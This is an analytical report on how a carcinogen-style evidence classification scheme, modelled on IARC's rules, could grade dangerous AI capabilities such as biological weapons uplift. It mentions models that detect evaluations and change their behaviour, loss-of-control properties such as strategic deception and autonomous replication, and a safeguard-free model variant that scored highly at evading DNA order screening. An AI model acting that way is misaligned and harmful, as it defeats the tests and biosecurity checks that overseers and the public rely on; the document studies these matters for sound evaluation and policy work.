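# Classifying dangerous AI capabilities when the evidence is weak and contested

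## What is being classified, and why the evidence is weak

Public health bodies use strength of evidence to classify substances that may cause harm but that nobody has fully studied. A panel of experts reviews the research on a substance and gives it a label, such as known, probable or possible, according to how good the evidence of harm is. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies carcinogens, runs the best-known scheme. Regulators can use the labels to act before the science is complete, and the public can use them to see how much is known.

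Companies and governments face a similar problem with advanced AI. Some AI models may be able to help a person make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, but the evidence on whether they can is thin and quickly goes out of date. Whether the carcinogen method could help with decisions about these models depends first on what the experts would be classifying.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, however likely or unlikely those circumstances are. Risk is the probability and size of the harm under actual conditions. Drain cleaner is a hazard because it can burn a child's throat. It is still a hazard in a locked cupboard in a house without children, but the risk there is close to nil. The risk becomes serious if someone leaves the same liquid in a lemonade bottle on the kitchen floor in a house with children, although the hazard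 has not changed.

IARC classifies only hazards, so two things in the same category may not be equally dangerous. Its newsletter (IARC, 2025) gives the example of tobacco smoking and processed meat, which are both in the top category because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing. Long-term smoking is still much more likely to give a person cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat.

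A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. The hazard is a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, points out that a model can be dangerous without misbehaving, by obediently doing what a malicious user asks. The risk from a capability depends on who can use the model, how well its filters work, and whether the user can also get the laboratory equipment and regulated materials that a weapon requires. A very capable model may therefore pose little risk if only a few vetted staff can use it.

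Search engines and textbooks also help wrongdoers, so testers try to measure uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. They give one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, set both the same task, and compare. In the simplest case,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline tools.

If 10 of 100 novices complete a procedure with the internet alone and 25 of 100 complete it with the model (invented numbers), the uplift is 15 percentage points. This figure depends heavily on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation of company policies, shows that OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A company that used last year's models as its baseline could report a small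 uplift every year while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

### How bad, and how sure

Most of the leading developers already sort their models by capability level, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. In the policies that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Critical level means that a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. Anthropic's policy at the time had one threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make and deploy weapons, and a higher one for substantially helping state weapons programmes. Microsoft used four levels, from low to critical.

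An evidence category rates how strong the evidence is that a hazard exists. A higher category on IARC's scale means greater certainty, but a hazard in the top category may cause less harm than one in the bottom category.

Company policies address certainty only briefly. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a "plausible" route from it to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of company policies, interprets this as requiring a probability above zero, and finds minimal detail on how OpenAI determines probability or severity. The levels themselves also mix certainty with capability. In 2025, several companies applied a higher level's safeguards because their tests could not rule out the dangerous ability. Two models may therefore be under the same safeguards even though testers have shown that one has the ability and have only failed to show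 that the other lacks it.

A third kind of label combines probability with severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, each with responses that developers specify in advance. In its simplest form, expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. This is useful for setting priorities, but the product does not show whether the one-in-a-thousand estimate comes from decades of data or from a guess. A regulator would want to know that when deciding whether to commission more research or impose a ban.

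The table keeps severity and certainty apart.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very severe harm possible | Finding exploitable flaws in critical software | Escaping human control permanently |
| Limited harm in each case | Writing text for scams and fraud | Weakening users' critical thinking |

The columns follow the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on guidance from more than 100 experts. The report describes robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks. For permanent loss of control, it describes laboratory demonstrations, theory and deep disagreement, with some experts taking human extinction seriously and others finding such outcomes implausible. The rows are a rougher judgement, because a scam can ruin its victim and millions of scams add up. A company's ladder would rank both capabilities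 in the top row near the top, while an evidence scheme would give that rank to both capabilities in the left-hand column.

Help with biological weapons belongs in the top row and has been moving left. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. The move reflects both better studies and more capable models.

### Why the evidence is weak

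The worst harms that experts fear from AI have not happened, so researchers have no cases to count, whereas research on carcinogens can begin with people who are already ill. Even where harm is occurring, its cause can be hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could come from AI assistance or simply from better detection. Waiting for incidents may not help much with loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, warn that the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from.

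Direct experiments are mostly out of the question. The obvious test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is to ask novices to make one. Such a study could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and its published results could serve as instructions. Some of the relevant data is also classified. Uuk and colleagues conclude from such limits that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds outside the experiment. A low grade would then reflect the ethical limits on testing and would not show that the capability is absent. This is a problem for any scheme that reserves its top category for direct proof.

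So researchers use proxies, such as having volunteers culture low-risk bacteria or synthesise ordinary pharmaceuticals, or giving the model written questions about laboratory work. A model's score may overstate its ability because the test questions were in its training data, or because a multiple-choice format allows shortcuts. The score may understate its ability because the testers put too little effort into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that bring out what a model can do.

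A model may also score badly because it recognises the test. Some models now detect signs of an evaluation and change their behaviour. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), reports that this has already undermined the validity of some evaluations. So while a successful demonstration of a dangerous ability, even in an artificial setting, establishes that the model can do that task there, a failed search may only mean that the searchers were unlucky or short of time.

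Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. An AI study describes particular models, and their successors may be much more capable, whereas an old study of benzene can still count because the substance is the same as it was in 1980. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year to reach print, the leading systems by then can complete tasks about three to eight times as long as those it describes could. The review by Uuk and colleagues, for example, appeared in October 2026 and covered models available up to mid-2025.

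Finally, the developers hold most of the data. IARC works from the openly available scientific literature, and a panel that applied the same rule to AI would miss much of the relevant evidence. Companies keep private much of what they know about their training data, problems during development and results on internal tests. They also have internal models more capable than those they have released. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The United Nations panel found that, despite some legal disclosure duties, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, from tests that the same companies largely designed.

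This last obstacle looks the most tractable because legislatures can compel disclosure, as the European Union and California have begun to do. Legislation can't make it safe to run an experiment on whether a model would help start a pandemic.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so policymakers may have to decide before they know what those effects are. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may impose measures that do nothing or do harm, and such measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

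The same work gives examples of the risks of acting early and of waiting. Some governance schemes decide which models need scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to raise performance by using more computing power when a model answers a question, so those early thresholds may measure the wrong thing. The risk of waiting is clearest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. If a government waited for firm evidence that such a model had a dangerous capability, copies would already be on private computers around the world by the time the evidence arrived.

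The United Nations panel restated the dilemma in July 2026 and was a little more hopeful, calling it serious but "not insurmountable". It listed harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These should all improve the evidence, but they do not help an official decide what to do this year with the evidence already available.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating acting and waiting as the only options. Measures differ in how burdensome they are and how easily a government can reverse them, so evidence can justify a reporting duty without justifying a ban. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a potentially catastrophic harm warrants an organised search for better evidence, rather than alarm or dismissal. Someone has to grade the evidence before anyone can follow that advice.

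### No existing scheme for AI

As of December 2026, no public body is known to classify AI capabilities the way IARC classifies carcinogens. The carcinogen model is an analogy for a scheme that would still have to be built.

*Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a 2020 blog post, had already borrowed from chemical regulation. It suggested that companies might register certain AI systems along with standard test results, much as chemical makers must register substances in the European Union. The proposal, which its author called a thought experiment, used a different part of the chemical regime, the duty to supply data, and did not include grades for the strength of the evidence. The United Nations panel has a standing mandate to document evidence, consensus and disagreement about AI, which is close to what a classifying body does before assigning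 a label.

The closest thing to a scheme for grading this evidence is a one-off study by Uuk and colleagues. They reviewed 19 recent studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated how well each study measured what it intended to measure, how fully it covered the property, and how well its results would apply to real use. They then used these ratings to place each property on a scale from highly implausible through speculative to highly plausible. Their overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". Like IARC's categories, this phrase describes the state of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

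Their study also contains a serious objection to copying the carcinogen model too closely. Loss of control would require several capabilities to work together over time, and evidence for a long causal chain is harder to collect than evidence for a short one. Such risks may therefore look less well established than simpler ones even when the danger is comparable, and requiring the same standard of evidence for every risk would favour attention to the simpler ones. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. But "probable" might then no longer mean the same thing for a cyberattack capability as for loss of control, and categories are useful largely because they keep the same meaning across very different hazards.

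## How carcinogens are sorted into known, probable and possible

IARC has classified more than a thousand agents, a term that covers chemicals, viruses, radiation, habits such as smoking and jobs such as painting. "Probably carcinogenic" can mean the same thing for all of them because every panel follows the same written rules, called the Preamble, which IARC last amended in January 2019 (IARC, 2019).

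### Choosing the agents and the experts

About every five years, IARC convenes an advisory group to recommend agents for review. Scientists, government agencies and members of the public can nominate candidates. The advisory group described in IARC (2024) gave candidates high, medium or no priority, based on the evidence of human exposure and whether there was enough research to support an evaluation. IARC may therefore never evaluate an agent that few scientists have studied, so an agent's absence from IARC's lists doesn't show that it is safe. IARC can also add an agent outside this cycle if a new hazard emerges or an old classification needs urgent re-evaluation.

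About a year before a meeting, IARC announces the agent and calls for data and experts. On 20 October 2025, for example, IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2025) named cannabis smoking for a meeting in November 2026. IARC then appoints a working group of scientists with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Recent groups have had about 20 members.

The members search and summarise the research, then meet for about eight days in Lyon. Subgroups on human cancer, animal cancer and mechanism each propose a grade for their own evidence, and a fourth subgroup describes how people come into contact with the agent. Someone unconnected with a study leads the discussion of it, so that scientists don't assess their own work. The whole group then revises and adopts the grades, and the chair proposes an overall category. The members aim for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement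 and not necessarily unanimity. If they still differ substantially, the published volume may describe the alternative views and how much support each had.

Working groups rely on openly available research, but they can use a company's unpublished studies of a pesticide or medicine if the company makes them public through its regulator before the meeting. Enough detail must be public for the working group to judge the quality of the work and check for selective reporting. A body that classified AI capabilities would need a similar arrangement for developers' private test results.

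### Grading the three streams

In studies of people, the working group looks for a positive association, meaning that cancer is more common among those with the exposure. Chance, bias or confounding can produce such an association even when the exposure does not cause cancer. Chance is more likely to do so in a small study. Bias is a flaw in how researchers chose the participants or measured exposure and disease. Confounding occurs when another factor is responsible for the association. For example, if coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, coffee may appear to cause lung cancer even if it does not.

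IARC defines the main grades for human evidence by whether the group can exclude these explanations:

- Sufficient evidence: the studies establish a causal association. They show a positive association, and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- Limited evidence: a causal interpretation of the association is credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence.
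- Inadequate evidence: the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or there are no studies.

"Limited" is a stronger grade than it sounds, because it means that scientists have seen an association and find a causal explanation believable. "Inadequate" covers both agents that nobody has studied in people and agents with many conflicting studies.

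IARC applies different criteria for the same terms when the evidence comes from animals. Evidence is sufficient if an agent causes more malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if both sexes develop more tumours or, exceptionally, if the tumours are very unusual in number, type, location or age of onset. Evidence is limited if, for example, it comes from a single experiment that doesn't meet this standard, or if only benign tumours increase. It is inadequate if the studies have flaws serious enough to prevent any conclusion, or if there are no data. Animal results count because most human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals cause tumours in at least one species. IARC considers it plausible, but not proven, that agents that cause tumours in animals also cause cancer in humans.

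The third stream is mechanism, or how the agent acts on the body. The working group checks the agent against ten key characteristics that known human carcinogens often share, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. Some of these are weak evidence on their own. For instance, harmless substances can also cause oxidative stress, another of the ten, so IARC advises caution when it appears without other characteristics.

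Mechanistic evidence is strong if results agree across several experimental systems and form a coherent picture. It is limited if it is suggestive but covers a narrow range of experiments or contains unexplained inconsistencies. It is inadequate if there are few or no data, if there are unresolved doubts about the studies, or if the results are negative. The group also records whether strong evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from experimental systems such as rodents, which can decide the final category.

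### Combining the grades

The table gives the whole combination rule. "Less than sufficient" means limited, inadequate or absent.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, or limited, or inadequate | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
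| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | Group 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, or limited, or inadequate | Group 2B |
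| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong in any system | Group 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |
| All other combinations | | | Group 3 |

Sufficient evidence in humans is enough to put an agent in Group 1. Otherwise, the classification depends mostly on how many of three kinds of evidence there are: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. An agent with two of these generally goes into Group 2A, provided that at least one involves people or human cells. An agent with only one generally goes into Group 2B.

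The proviso about human material can affect which group an agent goes into. In March 2026 an IARC working group put the flame retardant TCPP in Group 2A because it had sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in human primary cells, which come directly from human tissue. *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (Cattley, De Roos, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fungicide vinclozolin went into Group 2B. Vinclozolin also had sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, but the mechanistic evidence came from experimental systems.

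Agents in the same group can also have different evidence behind them. In June 2026 IARC placed three phthalates, which manufacturers use to soften plastic, in Group 2B. Two had sufficient evidence in animals, while the third had only limited evidence in animals but qualified because its mechanistic evidence was strong. To learn why an agent is in its group, readers have to look up the grade for each stream of evidence.

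An agent can be placed in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", without sufficient evidence of cancer in humans, based partly on its other effects in people's bodies. In 2023 a working group classified PFOA, a chemical used in making non-stick coatings, this way. The evidence from human cancer studies was limited, but PFOA caused cancer in animals, and studies of exposed people found strong evidence that it has key characteristics of carcinogens.

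A working group can use the class route to place an agent in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", without any cancer studies of that agent. It must have strong evidence that the agent resembles, in its mechanism, a class with at least one member already in Group 1 or 2A. The resemblance can be in chemical structure or biological activity, but it cannot place an agent in Group 1. IARC (2019) still listed aniline, an industrial chemical used in making dyes, in Group 3. A working group moved it to Group 2A in 2020 because it belongs to the aromatic amines, several of which cause cancer. This route may be useful for AI models, since a new model often arrives before outsiders have tested it but closely resembles one they have already tested.

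In exceptional cases, working groups may also choose a different category from the one the table gives, if they provide a clear rationale. Adjustments were more routine before 2019, when groups often used mechanistic evidence to move an agent up or down from the category that the cancer studies suggested. For example, they moved phenacetin, a painkiller, up to Group 1 and amitrole, a weedkiller, down to Group 3. The 2019 rules made mechanistic evidence a full stream with its own grades, so the table now covers most such cases.

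"Probably carcinogenic" does not mean a better than even chance, only that the evidence is stronger than for "possibly carcinogenic".

In July 2026, IARC listed 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A, 329 in Group 2B and 498 in Group 3. Cannabis smoking has since been added to Group 2A, bringing that group to 99 and the total to 1,061. Nearly half of the agents are in Group 3, which means they are not classifiable, even though IARC chooses agents partly because there is enough research on them to review.

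### Atrazine, from studies to category

Farmers use the weedkiller atrazine on corn, sorghum and sugarcane, although the European Union and other countries have banned it. In 1998 IARC placed it in Group 3. A working group of 22 scientists from 12 countries looked at it again in the autumn of 2025.

The human evidence rested on one type of cancer, non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which affects the immune system. Two studies compared exposure to atrazine or closely related weedkillers in people with and without the disease. Some of these lymphomas carry a particular chromosome rearrangement, which may stop damaged cells from dying. Among patients whose lymphomas had the rearrangement, the odds of exposure were about twice those in the comparison group (combined odds ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 3.68). The studies found no increase for lymphomas without the rearrangement.

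The working group could rule out bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, but not chance, so it graded the evidence as limited. This grade is cautious, since the interval excludes 1, the value for no association, and many journals would call such a result statistically significant. But the result comes from two studies and applies to one subtype of one cancer, and the results for other cancers were not consistently positive. If researchers look at enough cancers, one may show an association by chance.

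The animal evidence on atrazine was sufficient because several well-conducted studies found more malignant tumours in female rats. One strain developed mammary cancer and another cancer of the uterus. The mechanistic evidence was strong, but only in experimental systems. Among other effects, atrazine caused inflammation, suppressed the immune system in rodents and altered the effects of oestrogen.

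A substance goes into Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", when there is limited evidence in humans and either sufficient evidence in animals or strong mechanistic evidence. The working group relied on both combinations for atrazine. Atrazine would have stayed in Group 2A without any of the rat studies, but without the two lymphoma studies it would have had the same grades as vinclozolin and gone into Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". The higher classification therefore depended on the lymphoma studies, and chance could still explain their results.

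Cannabis smoking was classified in Group 2A in 2026. According to Reuters' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026), the working group based this on limited evidence of testicular cancer in people and strong evidence that the smoke causes biological changes linked to cancer. The classification applies to joints, pipes and water pipes, but not to vapes, oils, extracts or synthetic cannabinoids, which the review left out. A body that classified AI would also have to define the agent it was classifying, which could be a model, a model with its safeguards removed, or a model combined with particular tools.

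### Why evidence of absence is so demanding

IARC has a separate grade for evidence suggesting that an agent does not cause cancer. For human evidence, the grade requires several high-quality studies covering the full range of exposures that people are known to encounter. None of the studies may show a positive association at any level of exposure, and risk must not tend to rise as exposure increases. The group must be able to rule out bias and confounding, and the combined estimate must be precise.

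Precision is expensive. Relative risk is the cancer rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so a relative risk of 1 means no difference. Suppose that a study follows two groups of equal size and finds *n* cases of a rare cancer in each. The relative risk is 1, and the 95% confidence interval runs approximately

from exp(−1.96 × √(2/*n*)) to exp(1.96 × √(2/*n*)).

With 27 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.59 to 1.7. The study found no effect, but its result is compatible with a 70% increase in risk. The researchers would need about 850 cases in each group to bring the upper limit down to 1.1. If one person in a thousand develops the cancer during the study, that means following 850,000 people in each group.

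A much smaller study can detect a large hazard. With 54 cases among exposed people and 27 among unexposed people, the relative risk would be 2, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.2. A study that can identify a carcinogen may therefore still be far too small to rule one out.

Cancer sometimes appears more than 20 years after the first exposure, so IARC does not accept a study as evidence that a substance does not cause cancer if the latency period is much shorter than about 30 years. If researchers follow factory workers for ten years and find many extra tumours, the result can count against the chemical at once, but finding none may only mean that they stopped too early.

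Evidence suggesting that an agent does not cause cancer in humans applies only to the cancers, populations, levels of exposure and lengths of follow-up studied, and no study can exclude a very small risk. To reach the same conclusion for animals, IARC expects well-conducted studies of both sexes in at least two species, and the conclusion again applies only to the conditions tested.

IARC used to have a Group 4, for agents that were probably not carcinogenic. Oregon State University's *Agents Classified by the IARC Monographs, Volumes 1–118* (2017) lists only one agent in that group, out of 1,001. IARC removed the group in its 2019 revision, according to *Hazard classification of IARC* by BBEMG, a Belgian research group on electromagnetic fields.

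If thorough study finds no evidence that an agent causes cancer, the agent now goes into Group 3, alongside agents that scientists have barely studied. The working group may add a sentence describing it as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity, but the category is the same. This seems a poor feature to copy for AI, because a regulator would want the label to show whether skilled testers have spent months looking for a dangerous ability in a model or nobody has tested it.

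### How other agencies sort the same evidence

The European Union's chemicals regulation sorts carcinogens into three categories. Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, classified mainly on human evidence. Category 1B is for presumed human carcinogens, classified mainly on animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is not convincing enough for 1A or 1B. The system applies only to substances and mixtures, so it does not classify habits or occupations.

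The US National Toxicology Program publishes a list with two categories: known to be a human carcinogen, and reasonably anticipated to be one. The list has no category for agents that meet neither standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses five descriptors: carcinogenic to humans, likely to be carcinogenic, suggestive evidence, inadequate information, and not likely to be carcinogenic.

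The table shows how some common patterns of evidence would usually be classified. The classifications are approximate because the EU and the EPA weigh all the evidence together and leave more to judgement than IARC's own table does.

| Evidence | IARC | EU | National Toxicology Program | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing human studies | Group 1 | 1A | Known | Carcinogenic |
| Sufficient animal evidence, no useful human studies | Group 2B | 1B | Reasonably anticipated | Likely |
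| Limited human evidence and little else | Group 2B | 2 | Reasonably anticipated | Suggestive |
| Animal tumours from a mechanism that does not operate in humans | Group 3 | No classification | Not listed | Not likely |

The schemes agree when human evidence is strong and differ most over an agent that causes cancer in animals but hasn't been properly studied in people. IARC would call it possibly carcinogenic, while the EPA could call it likely to be carcinogenic and the EU would usually presume that it is. The agencies can interpret the same rat studies in the same way and still use different labels, which someone who saw only the labels might mistake for a disagreement about the science. The same is likely to happen if several countries build their own schemes for classifying AI capabilities.

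The agencies do sometimes disagree about the science. The EPA has long described atrazine as not likely to be carcinogenic to humans, because it holds that the mammary tumours in rats come from a hormonal mechanism that does not operate in people. IARC took a similar view of those tumours in 1998. When IARC changed its classification in 2025, the EPA dismissed the change, according to Health Policy Watch's *US EPA Dismisses WHO Cancer Agency Determination That Widely Used Herbicide*. IARC's 2025 group had additional evidence, including the uterine tumours and the human lymphoma studies, so the dispute is no longer only about mammary tumours in one strain of rat.

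The EPA can also include dose in its label. It has described alachlor, a weedkiller that IARC reviewed alongside atrazine, as likely to be carcinogenic at high doses but not likely at low doses. IARC put alachlor in Group 2A, and its groups don't distinguish between high and low doses.

### The complaint about dose

The most common criticism of IARC's categories is that they don't reflect how much of something it takes to cause harm. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, alongside tobacco smoking, it estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer roughly 15- to 30-fold. At the time, the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to estimate the causes of death and illness, attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

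Boobis and colleagues (2016), a group of toxicologists, argue against classifying carcinogens by hazard alone in *Classification Schemes for Carcinogenicity Based on Hazard-Identification Have Become Outmoded*. They trace the approach to the 1970s, when scientists thought they could divide chemicals into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. They argue that it can put processed meat in the same category as mustard gas, although the two differ enormously in potency and in how they act. They blame this for needless health scares, the loss of useful products and public money spent on unnecessary research. They prefer assessments that combine hazard with dose and exposure.

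The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the State Department took up the complaint on 8 June 2026. HHS's *Joint Statement on the Preeminence of the U.S. Government Regulating Health Risks* (2026) says that Americans should not automatically treat international bodies' conclusions as definitive. The departments also objected that IARC's work tends to "blur the line between hazard and true risk", according to *US says American agencies should lead health risk decisions* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. As an example, they said that IARC equates red meat with tobacco. CropLife America (2026), a trade association for pesticide makers, welcomed the statement.

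The example is wrong about red meat, which is in Group 2A. Only processed meat shares Group 1 with tobacco, and even there IARC had published an estimate of the risk along with the category. The complaint is stronger as a point about communication, because the headlines focused on the category.

IARC had set out its answer in November 2025, seven months before the US statement. It said that identifying a hazard is often the first step in a full risk assessment, which other national and international bodies carry out, and that good prevention policy typically relies on both. It also acknowledged that people easily misunderstand the difference between hazard and risk. IARC's rules also give a reason for listing hazards even when the risk looks low. Many people may have small exposures, and in many populations nobody has measured the exposure, so an agency that waited for a good estimate of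 risk would say nothing about those cases.

This is a good defence of what IARC does, since its categories have no legal force of their own and it makes no recommendations about regulation. The defence is weaker where a law acts directly on the hazard category. In the EU, a classification in Category 1A or 1B generally brings a ban on selling the substance to consumers, subject to exceptions and concentration limits. Boobis and colleagues' criticism is stronger there, because the regulator may never ask how likely the harm is in a particular use.

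The separation also depends on readers knowing there is a second step. Reuters reported that shares in several cannabis companies fell by 1% to 7% after the 2026 announcement, although IARC had not estimated how much cancer cannabis smoking causes. Investors may have been reacting sensibly to the prospect of regulation, but members of the public who saw the news would still not have known how worried to be. For AI, where the possible harms range from scams to pandemics, a classifying body could reduce this confusion by publishing a severity rating next to every evidence category.

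## Grading each kind of evidence about an AI capability

Before grading evidence about an AI model, a panel has to decide which version of the model it is assessing, because testers who examine different versions may reach opposite conclusions.

### Choosing the unit

A panel could classify the bare model, which is the trained system with no other software around it. It could classify the model with tools added and safeguards removed, which comes closest to the model's full capability. It could also classify the product that customers receive, including its filters, or a family of related models together.

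The choice of which model version to test made a large difference when SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* measured whether a model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused to try. A "railfree" version, which lacked the trained tendency to refuse, set a new high score, although its approach would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. A panel that tested only the launch version would have found no sign of the ability.

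A third result comes from a test of the released product's safeguards. After a limited release, SecureBio sent the product a set of prompts, and it refused 66% of the high-risk ones. The best products refuse more than 90%.

Test results also depend on the model's tools and settings. A model that can search the web, run code and check its own work may solve problems that the model alone cannot. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find the limit of what it can do, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting it offers, because most people use the model that way. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the two sets of results apply to different conditions.

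Some studies can only support a finding about a family of models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) let novices switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their result describes the leading models of mid-2025 as a group and does not show how any one of them would have performed alone. A family classification would stay useful longer than a classification of a single model, but it would also cover members that are much weaker than the rest.

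The best default for a scheme that classifies hazards is to assess the model with tools added and safeguards removed, because someone may steal a copy or get past the filters. Decisions about risk are better based on the released product. This distinction mostly disappears for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

Even this default leaves some hard cases. Before releasing one of its models, Amazon found that it gave people material help in planning radiological attacks. Amazon then trained the model on examples meant to counter this and updated its content filter. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds when Amazon retested it. The filter is a separate safeguard, but the extra training changed the model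 itself. A panel would therefore have to record which version it had classified and reassess the model if the developer retrained it.

### Four streams and their grades

IARC grades human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately, but evidence about an AI capability falls more naturally into four streams. The grades below are a proposal, and no public body uses them.

| Stream | Sufficient | Limited | Inadequate |
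|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials of human uplift | At least two independent randomised trials, or one very large one, show a clear improvement on realistic tasks, including hands-on work where the harm requires it. Chance and bias are unlikely explanations. | Trials show a credible improvement, but chance could explain it, or the tasks took place only on paper or a computer. | The trials are too small, too old or too inconsistent to support a conclusion, or there are none. |
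| Proxy tests | Several independent tests with strong elicitation show expert-level ability across the harmful task, and scores on such tests have predicted what people achieve in trials. | Models do well, but nobody has shown that the scores predict what people achieve. | Elicitation was weak, the answers may have leaked, or the tester published too little to judge. |
| Component skills and similar models | Testers have demonstrated every essential skill and shown that the skills work together, or a nearly identical model has the capability. | Testers have demonstrated some of the skills and assumed the rest, or the similar model differs in ways that could matter. | The argument rests only on the model's general ability. |
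| Real incidents | Investigators establish that the model gave essential help towards serious harm, and that the person could not readily have got it elsewhere. | A model plausibly helped, but its contribution is uncertain. | There are no known incidents, or only reports that a suspect used AI. |

Biological misuse is the best case for trying out these grades, because researchers have studied it in more ways than any other dangerous capability.

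### Trials with people

The first trials compared written answers and plans. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The internet-only participants were a control group, although Gupta and colleagues list the study among those without one. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND trial of 15 teams, using models from summer 2023, also found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

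Anthropic got a much clearer result two years later, in trials described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans and found substantially fewer critical failures in those made with Claude 4 models. The control group scored about 25%, compared with about 63% for participants with Claude Opus 4 (2.53 times as high) and about 42% for those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 times as high).

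These are large effects, but outsiders can't easily judge them. Anthropic did not publish its scoring rubric. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which nobody could reach if the scale stops at 100%. The groups also seem to have been small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

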